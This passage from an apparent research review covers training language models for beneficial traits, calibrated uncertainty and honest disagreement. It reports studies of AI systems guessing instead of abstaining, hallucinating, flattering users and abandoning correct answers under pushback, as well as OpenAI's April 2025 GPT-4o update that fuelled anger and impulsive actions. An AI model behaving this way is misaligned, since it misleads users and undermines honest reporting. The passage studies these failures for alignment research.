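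The experiment provides little evidence on whether rare personas need more training. Sarcasm, poetry and flattery are all common in ordinary text, each persona received similar training, and the main results are averages over all 11. A commenter on *a list of research directions in character training*, another LessWrong post, expects a deep character to be easier to create when it draws on a persona the base model has already learned. Researchers could test this with the same method by training common and rare personas on increasing numbers of examples and recording how many it takes for the model to adopt each one.

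### Rewarding beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reward to strengthen 15 traits that developers want, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, each designed to put one trait under pressure. In one, the user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a study that the assistant cited earlier. Each conversation had its own marking criteria, and in this case they included clearly withdrawing the claim and not inventing another source.

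The researchers trained one model on a mixture of 5 per cent trait conversations and 95 per cent ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. A second model had the same amount of training on ordinary tasks alone. On new conversations that tested seven of the traits, the first model scored 0.607 and the second 0.406. The first also did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and helpfulness, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

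The traits also carried over between subjects. When the 5 per cent consisted only of health conversations, the model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. When the 5 per cent contained no health or science conversations, the model still improved on health tests. The trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts or further training on bad medical advice.

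This looks like emergent misalignment in reverse, with good conduct in one area making good conduct more likely elsewhere, and Jagadeesh and colleagues cite the persona selection model as a motivation. But the comparison can't rule out the simpler explanation that some of the gain came from practice at careful, well-graded conversation and not from the traits, because the second model had no extra conversations with detailed marking criteria. A third model, rewarded on similar conversations for something neutral such as clear organisation, would help separate the two explanations.

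The traits were also fairly common at the start. A model that scores 0.406 without the special training must already show a good deal of the wanted behaviour, which the reward could then strengthen. These traits are much closer to the top row of the sampling table than to the bottom one. The results show that 5 per cent of training can make a fairly common trait much more reliable, but they don't show what reward can do for a trait the model almost never displays. OpenAI describes the 15 traits as a starting point for research, not as its answer to what values AI should have.

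Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own training data for *Beneficial Trait RL*, a December 2026 replication, because OpenAI didn't release its data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers to each prompt. The main results held up. The model improved on the traits in fields left out of training, did better on other safety tests, and was harder to push into a harmful persona. The same approach gave much weaker results on the other two models they tested, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

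The run produced 51,200 answers. A behaviour with a fixed probability of 0.001 would appear about 51 times, while one with a probability of one in a million would have only a 5 per cent chance of appearing. A run of this size could therefore strengthen an uncommon trait but would almost certainly miss a very rare one.

Samyani and Jozdien, however, suspect that the results were weaker because their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to improve the other models and because newer models had less room to improve. They don't blame rarity. The lack of room to improve also fits the sampling arithmetic. If a model shows a trait in 99 per cent of its replies, only about 15 per cent of groups of 16 contain a reply without it. The same share contain a reply with the trait if the model shows it in 1 per cent of its replies. When a judge scores replies by degree, the other groups still provide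 some contrast, but the judge has to tell good replies from slightly better ones.

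## Calibrated uncertainty

Calibration is harder to see than most traits, because a single reply can't show it. Suppose a contestant answers ten quiz questions, saying "80 per cent sure" about five answers, of which four are right, and "60 per cent sure" about the other five, of which three are right. On this quiz, the contestant is perfectly calibrated. A second contestant who gives the same answers but says "95 per cent sure" every time is overconfident by 25 points, since only 70 per cent of the answers are right. A third who gives the same answers and says "70 per cent sure" every time is also calibrated, but nobody can use that figure to tell which answers are more likely to be right.

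Ten questions are too few to test calibration. Someone whose 80 per cent confidence is accurate in the long run will get exactly four out of five such answers right only about 41 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore use hundreds or thousands of questions and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE). They group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its group. The first and third contestants have an ECE of 0, and the second has an ECE of 0.25.

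In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The *answer probability* is how often the model gives a particular answer when asked the same question many times. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that this probability was low for each date. The *stated confidence* is how much certainty the model expresses, which seems quite high when it gives a date without qualification. *Abstention* means declining to answer, which the model could have done but didn't. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

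### Hedging is common in text

If calibration were hard to train only because it is rare, we might expect uncertain speakers to be scarce in the training text. They aren't. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted phrases of certainty and uncertainty on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They used the part of it included in the Pile, a popular pretraining corpus at the time. The table gives the number of phrases per million words:

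| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, such as "I'm sure" | 280 | 104 |
| Uncertain, such as "It could be" | 222 | 436 |

People who answer questions online are the closest thing on the web to the Assistant, and here they used the uncertain phrases about four times as often as the certain ones. Training on this text therefore exposes a model to many examples of helpers expressing uncertainty.

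However, many of these phrases had little to do with confidence. Zhou and colleagues read samples of the posts and found that people wrote "I think" to soften a correction and "I'm sure it's a simple error" to admit they were lost. In 100 posts containing "100%", 44 writers negated it and only three used it to express complete certainty. Percentages such as 50, 95 and 100 were far more common than others in the Pile, perhaps because of phrases like "95% confidence interval" and "100% organic".

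The researchers also had GPT-3 complete answers that began with such phrases. When the answer began "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 got 57 per cent of a set of trivia questions right. That model is now obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The counts are still useful because they show that helpers on one network of sites commonly use words that express uncertainty. But finding out how many of those helpers were calibrated would require collecting many claims by each writer and checking how they turned out.

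### Why copying a hedge doesn't work

Even if the web were full of perfectly calibrated people, a model that learned to imitate them could still be badly calibrated, because their hedges reflect their own knowledge rather than the model's.

Imagine a doctor who writes 1,000 quiz answers for a training set, half on medicine and half on geography. The doctor knows medicine well and geography poorly, and states the right confidence for each. The model has read every atlas but is weaker on medicine. After fine-tuning, it imitates the doctor's stated confidence perfectly:

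| Subject | Stated by both | Doctor is right | Model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Geography | 50% | 50% | 95% |

The doctor's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. The model is overconfident by 30 points in medicine and underconfident by 45 in geography, so its ECE is 0.375. Comparing its average confidence (70 per cent) with its overall accuracy (77.5 per cent) would hide most of this error, because the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel.

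Training on more of the doctor's answers wouldn't help, because the model would only imitate the doctor more exactly. It needs examples in which the stated confidence matches how often the model itself is right, and no human author knows how often that is. Imitating human hedges might still make the model partly calibrated, because facts that people find obscure are often rare in text too.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how much it matters whether hedges match the model's knowledge. They sampled 12 answers to each of a set of trivia questions from the base model Llama 2 7B and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar each question was. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model. The first learned the correct answer to every question. The second learned the correct answers to familiar questions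 and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. The third was trained on "I don't know" equally often, but for questions chosen regardless of familiarity.

On new questions, the first version gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar, while the second said "I don't know" more often. The third said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not the question was familiar, so it hadn't learned when to use the phrase. Other people's hedges probably fall somewhere between the second and third training sets.

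Kang and colleagues think that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, so it learns the kind of answer such questions usually have. In another experiment, they used multiple-choice questions with options A to D and arranged the training set so that the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model split its guesses between B and C. By the same reasoning, if a developer trains a model on an expert's confident answers to questions the model can't answer, the model learns to answer unfamiliar questions confidently.

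In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the damage done by fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know. They asked Google's base model PaLM 2-S a large set of factual questions, using ten different prompts for each. They called a fact unknown if the model never produced the right answer, even with 16 extra samples per prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

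The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped early, before it had learned most of them, the unknown facts did little harm. If training continued until it had learned them all, they did a lot. A straight line fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known share) − 8.3 × (unknown share)

Accuracy is in per cent, and each share is the fraction of the training set that consists of learned facts of that kind. When all the training facts were unknown to the model, long training also damaged its existing knowledge. Accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably got right fell from 95.6 per cent after brief training to 55.8 per cent at the end. Similar damage appeared on types of question left out of training, which suggests that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowing.

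Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43 per cent right. Per 100 questions, the replacement led to about 7 fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

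The researchers tested only one model on short factual questions. But they say their results are consistent with several other studies, and that the developers of Llama 3 applied the same lesson by matching the model's fine-tuning examples to what it had learned in pretraining.

Calibration therefore differs from sarcasm or a pirate voice. The same pirate dialogue can train any model, but when to say "I don't know" depends on the model. A developer can't copy suitable examples from the web, and examples made for last year's model may be wrong for this year's. The developer has to test each new model first, which takes computing time. Gekhman and colleagues ran PaLM 2-S 170 times per question, more than 15 million times in all. That is expensive for an academic experiment, but it needs no human writing, and a large developer could easily afford it.

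### What base models already know about their own answers

Training a model to report its uncertainty would be much harder if it had no internal sign of which answers were likely to be wrong. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the answer probabilities of three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were poorly calibrated. But Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when these were suitably formatted.

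Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended this to open-ended questions. They sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped them by meaning, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. The model's confidence was the share of replies in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 replies said Paris, its confidence would be 70 per cent. They counted its answer as right if the largest group matched the true answer.

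They ran more than 650 such evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several companies. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

Pretraining can produce calibration without anyone aiming for it. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70 per cent on questions where that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Lowering the probability to 60 per cent would reduce its loss by about 0.03 bits per question on average. Pretraining is designed to reduce this loss, so it should find any such adjustment that is easy for the model to make. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds the easy adjustments,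 and can prove only weaker versions of that claim.

Pretraining doesn't calibrate a model's stated confidence the way it calibrates the model's answer probabilities. When a text gives a correct answer, the loss compares the model's prediction with the truth. But the loss for a phrase like "I'm 90 per cent sure" compares the prediction only with what the writer said, so the model learns how likely the writer is to claim 90 per cent. Even the answer probabilities can be wrong where most writers share a misconception, because the model learns to predict what people write.

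Well-calibrated probabilities also don't prevent false statements. A base model that has never seen someone's birthday might give each date a probability of about one in 365. Those probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but a reply sampled from them would almost always name the wrong date. Kalai and colleagues show that the problem also affects facts the model has seen. They expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once.

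Nakkiran and colleagues found two conditions that often broke the calibration. One was reasoning in writing before answering. Their theory requires that the model can roughly predict its answer before it starts writing, and it usually can't do this on a hard mathematics problem. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on school mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up a fairly small share of the samples.

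The other was post-training, which usually made models overconfident. The researchers compared the base version of Mistral 7B with two post-trained versions. The one with only supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, while the one that also had DPO was clearly miscalibrated. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO. This fits the finding by Xie and colleagues, mentioned at the start, that reward-optimising methods induced overconfidence.

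For short factual answers, the information needed for calibration largely exists before post-training begins, but what the model says doesn't reliably reflect it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reported that models could learn to predict whether they would get a question right, though these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. Teaching a model to express this information seems easier than teaching it self-knowledge from nothing, but what it learns may not carry over to every subject.

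### How reward affects calibration

Post-training often rewards guessing. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero.

On a test of 100 questions, a model might be certain to get 60 right and have a one-in-four chance on each of the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60, and if it guesses, it scores 70 on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers optimise their models for such tests, so the models learn to guess instead of abstaining.

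The remedy is to take away points for errors. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75, and 9 points for 0.9. On the test above, with a penalty of 3, guessing on the 40 uncertain questions would lower the average score from 60 to −20.

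Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for existing benchmarks to state how confident a model should be before it answers. Without a stated threshold, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains make different trade-offs, and neither is clearly better. A model that abstains at the right point for every stated threshold would show what they call behavioural calibration, even if it never mentioned a percentage.

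Kang and colleagues trained models with two such reward schemes. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The first also gave −3 for abstaining, so guessing could never score worse than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. The second gave 0 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile only above 60 per cent confidence, and the model abstained more often as questions became less familiar. Training started from the same base model under both schemes, so the difference can't have come from the pretraining text.

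Abstention still gives the user only a yes or a no about whether the model is sure enough. To train stated confidence, a developer can use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to someone who reports their true probability. The Brier score is a common one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added it to the usual reward for correctness. If the model gives an answer with stated confidence q, and c is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the reward is

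R = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when q = p. With p = 0.7, stating 70 per cent confidence gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 100 per cent gives 0.40. When q = p, the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

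The correctness term is necessary because a model rewarded on the Brier penalty alone could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0 per cent confidence. Some other scoring rules have this problem even with the correctness term. With the logarithmic score, an honest "50 per cent" earns 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19 on average, while a deliberate error at 0 per cent earns 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can't exceed 1.

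Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and in two-thirds of cases they had removed some of the paragraphs the model needed. They compared their reward with ordinary reinforcement learning for correctness. They also tested both models on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics:

| Model | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
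|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the training task, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On other tasks, it halved the base model's calibration error to 21 points, which is still large. The model sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

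Damani and colleagues measured the base model's ECE of 0.53 by asking it to state its confidence as a number. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models, including the Qwen2.5 family, to be well calibrated, but they measured how often each answer came up in repeated samples. The questions and prompts also differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, we would expect this difference if the model had useful information about its own answers but hadn't learned to report it.

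Prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty improved calibration much less than changing the reward did. The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.37 on the training task, which fell to 0.34 when it was prompted to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

Reinforcement learning suits calibrated uncertainty better than it suits most other rare traits. A model asked for a percentage readily gives many different ones, so the training samples are varied. The reward also depends on the model's own answers, which avoids the doctor's problem and keeps the target up to date as the model improves.

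Training for calibrated uncertainty mainly requires a grader that has the right answers. This is easy for trivia and mathematics but hard for a biography of a little-known person, where the grader is often another model. Kang and colleagues found that such a grader's scores are also guesses on unfamiliar topics, and that scores that are too high do more harm than scores that are too low. When they trained graders to avoid giving high scores to unfamiliar material, reinforcement learning produced more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

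### How often leading models guess

Recent models differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its authors work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't right, including refusals and partial answers. A model that gets 70 out of 100 questions right, gives 15 wrong answers and declines 15 has a rate of 50 per cent.

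A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the responses it didn't get right. In autumn 2026, the rates of leading models ranged from 4 per cent to more than 50. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, gives 4 per cent for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. (Effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before answering.) Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67. The net score appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, about 12 per cent of Claude's responses were wrong, out of the 21 per cent it didn't get right, which is a hallucination rate of roughly 57 per cent.

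The spread in rates between companies suggests that post-training makes much of the difference in how often a model guesses, as it did in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. AI companies train on much the same public web, so we would expect their models to have similar rates if the scarcity of modest speakers there determined how often they guess. Google's rates have also changed too much within a year for changes in the web to explain. Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, had a rate of 88 per cent on the original version of the test.

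This evidence is indirect, however. The companies don't publish their training data. They filter the web differently and add different machine-written text. Google also changed its pretraining between the two generations, and Artificial Analysis changed the questions.

Models also have different amounts of knowledge, which affects the rate because the denominator includes only questions the model didn't get right. Fable 5.2 guesses on most of the questions it can't answer, but it still has the best overall score, partly because there are so few of those questions.

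Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high hallucination rate. Out of 100 questions, such a model might be 95 per cent sure of its answer to 70, 60 per cent sure on 20 and 10 per cent sure on the other 10. The net score subtracts one point for each error, so by the formula above, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. It answers 90 questions, gets 78.5 right on average and 11.5 wrong, and declines 10. Its net score is 67, the same as Fable 5.2's, and its hallucination rate is 53 per cent.

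A low rate doesn't prove good calibration either, because a model that refuses every question has a rate of zero. The very small LFM3-1.7B comes just behind the two Gemini models, at 8 per cent, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1 per cent. With roughly one to two billion parameters, these models can't store many facts, so they could get such low rates by declining most questions. To distinguish a calibrated model from a cautious one, a test would have to require a confidence with every answer, or state several thresholds and measure whether the model changes its behaviour to match.

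How tests score abstention may also affect what developers train for. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's main index of model ability now gives 10 per cent of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent to a low hallucination rate. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, answering one of the declined questions would add about 0.036 points to its index score if the answer is right and subtract 0.125 if it is wrong. Guessing is therefore worthwhile only above about 78 per cent confidence, whereas under right-or-wrong grading it would be worthwhile at any confidence above zero.

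Developers could find out how much post-training affects how often a model guesses by testing the same model before and after it. A base model needs a few example questions and answers in its prompt to show the format, and some of those answers would have to be "I don't know". If base models from different companies guessed at similar rates and the finished models didn't, post-training would be the likely cause of the difference.

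## Honest disagreement

A model that knows how likely its answer is to be right still has to decide what to do when the user disagrees. There are four cases:

| | Model holds its position | Model yields |
|---|---|---|
| User is wrong | Honest disagreement | Sycophancy |
| User is right | Stubbornness | Honest correction |

Developers want a model that keeps its answer when a user wrongly disagrees and changes it when the user is right. Training only against sycophancy teaches only the first behavior, and it can make the model stubborn.

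Suppose 1,000 users each make a claim, and 200 of them are wrong. The table compares four models:

| Model | Errors corrected | True statements disputed | Good responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Always objects | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Objects at random, half the time | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Catches 90% of errors, disputes 5% of true statements | 180 | 40 | 940 |

A test that counted only corrected errors would give the top rank to the model that always objects. The model that always agrees responds well in 80 per cent of conversations without distinguishing true statements from false ones, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy might not notice that it never corrects an error. Objecting more often helps only if the model can tell when the user is wrong, and even then the benefit depends on how often users are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 users were wrong,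 the model in the last row would make 18 useful corrections and dispute 49 true statements.

An objection can be worth taking seriously even when the user gives no reason. Suppose users dispute half of a model's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. Out of 100 answers that the model is 80 per cent sure of, they will dispute 10 wrong ones and 8 right ones, so after an objection the model should be only 44 per cent sure. If it was 99 per cent sure before the objection, it should still be about 95 per cent sure. A model should therefore yield less readily the more confident it was, which makes calibration part of honest disagreement.

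### Disagreement in web text

Strangers disagree constantly online, and some do it well. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to contest it. When an argument changes a poster's view, the poster replies with a delta symbol (Δ) and explains why. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) reports that the forum had more than 3 million users by March 2023. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) used the forum to study which arguments persuade people, and noted that many posters keep their opinion even in this favourable setting.

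The forum therefore contains plenty of polite disagreement and clearly marked changes of mind. However, the people who change their minds are mostly the posters who asked for a discussion. The forum exists to change their minds, not those of the challengers, whose role is closer to the Assistant's.

We can compare people and models more directly when both give advice. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, collected 3,027 requests for personal advice with replies written by people, and had eight models answer the same requests. GPT-4o then judged how often the replies showed each of these habits:

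| Habit | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Comforts the user without any criticism | 22% | 76% |
| Uses hedged, indirect language | 20% | 87% |
| Suggests only ways to cope, not ways to change the situation | 17% | 53% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 60% | 90% |

These human helpers usually gave blunt advice. If models copied the typical adviser in their training text, they would challenge users far more often than these eight models did. The human replies came from existing research datasets, so they may not represent the web as a whole, and the models are now old.

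Cheng and colleagues also used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In one, the poster couldn't find a bin in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The top-voted comment blamed the poster, while GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up. On average, the eight models told 42 per cent of the posters blamed by the top comment that they had done nothing wrong.

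Frankness is therefore not rare, even among helpers. Tactful frankness may be rarer, but these figures can't show whether it is, because a reply that both comforts and criticizes isn't counted as comforting. The figures also come from single replies, so they don't show how many advisers would change their minds when given a good reason. There still seems to be no count of helpers who are frank, tactful and willing to change their minds for a good reason.

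### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes models sycophantic. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions before preference training, and that this training neither strengthened nor weakened the tendency. In 2023, nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. That year, Sharma and colleagues found that human raters often preferred well-written sycophantic answers, and that reward models trained on human ratings often gave such answers higher scores.

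Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that these studies measured different behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B" alongside the question. They took the model's probabilities for its own answer and for the suggested one, and calculated two quantities:

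lead = log [p(own answer) / p(suggested answer)], without the claim

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 1.5 is enough to switch a model with a lead of 1, but a push of 3, twice as large, is not enough for a model with a lead of 6. A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore be just as easily influenced as one that often does.

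Every base model moved towards the claim, and moved further when it came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Post-training mostly kept this ranking of sources, but it also made the models hold their answers much more firmly, usually without a matching gain in accuracy. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, so some of the effect isn't social.

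Yao and colleagues then let the model answer first and replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. At every level of confidence, the post-trained models gave up more correct answers than their base versions. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had got right. When the same sentence came with the original question, it changed their answers on only 12 to 52 per cent. Most of these models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones, so they don't seem to have been weighing evidence.

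This explains much of the old dispute, since Perez and colleagues had studied opinions stated in the prompt and other researchers had studied pushback. But it doesn't settle when caving to pushback begins. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models and found that it usually began before post-training. Their questions were short moral stories, including one about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every model started from the same position, and compared the effect of a user's disagreement with that of a neutral remark. A model may abandon a verdict written for it more readily than a correct answer it gave itself, which could explain some of the difference from Yao and colleagues' results.

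Disagreement initially made OLMo-3 7B 24 percentage points more likely to drop its verdict. The effect grew to 59 points within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when developers added text containing instructions and answers. In Apertus 8B, the effect changed little until supervised fine-tuning. A recent base model may therefore have learned some of its sycophancy from text that developers chose, so testing base models no longer isolates the effect of ordinary web text.

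Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests after each main stage of training on SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The table gives the average sycophancy score of the three models, in per cent:

| Test | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer under pushback | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
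| Agrees with the user's stated opinion (50 is neutral) | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user when giving advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Supervised fine-tuning had by far the largest effect on advice, and preference training added little on any of the tests. Flattery in personal advice therefore seems to come mainly from the example answers developers use in fine-tuning. The base models scored high for abandoning right answers, which conflicts with Yao and colleagues' findings. But this test used up to four increasingly forceful objections, and base models often gave malformed replies that the researchers had to filter out.

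Preference training may still have an indirect influence. Yang and colleagues point out that other chatbots that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy in OLMo-3 emerged at the DPO stage, and that a teacher model can pass it on through preference pairs that have nothing to do with agreement. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs made little difference, so inspecting the data for flattery may not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

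Human preferences favour agreement only weakly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons. In a set from Anthropic, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. The difference was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on the answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a set from five countries. Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was right. But on false claims about morals or relationships, the difference in Chatbot Arena rose to 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

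Training can magnify a weak preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a small amount of training by reward makes a model more sycophantic if answers that endorse a user's mistake receive higher rewards, on average, than answers that correct it. They collected 64 answers of each kind for questions in which the user stated a false belief, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

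The size of the effect depends on how often the model already endorses the mistake. The earlier formula is new odds = old odds × exp(Δr/β). If a model endorses a mistake in 20 per cent of its replies and Δr/β = 1, training raises this to about 40 per cent. If it does so in only 0.1 per cent of replies, the same reward raises it to less than 0.3 per cent. A model that hardly ever endorses a mistake is therefore fairly safe from a slightly biased reward.

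The usual explanation of sycophancy is that the model learns to seek the user's approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, suggest that the model often just gives too much weight to a claim in the prompt. They gave multiple-choice questions to two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). The models followed false claims more often when these were attributed to experts or reference works than when the user made them. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference to how often they followed the user's mistakes. That is some evidence against approval-seeking, but the models were told in both versions of the prompt that their score depended only on accuracy, which may have removed any reason to please the user.

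### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the rewards used to train GPT-4o, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday night, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

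The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. These ratings reflect what users believe at the time, and people who are wrong often can't tell a good correction from a mistake by the model, so they may give the correction a thumbs-down.

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

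OpenAI describes its updates as new post-training on a pretrained model, so GPT-4o's pretraining text presumably stayed much the same. If so, a shortage of candid speakers on the web can't explain why the model became more sycophantic within one update. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, since the update also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

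### Training a model to disagree

The simplest remedy for sycophancy is to fine-tune the model on examples of honest disagreement. In each example, a user gives a wrong answer to a question with a known answer, and the reply gives the right one. In 2023, Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy with similar synthetic data. But if the user is wrong in every example, the rule "contradict the user" fits the data as well as "say what is true".

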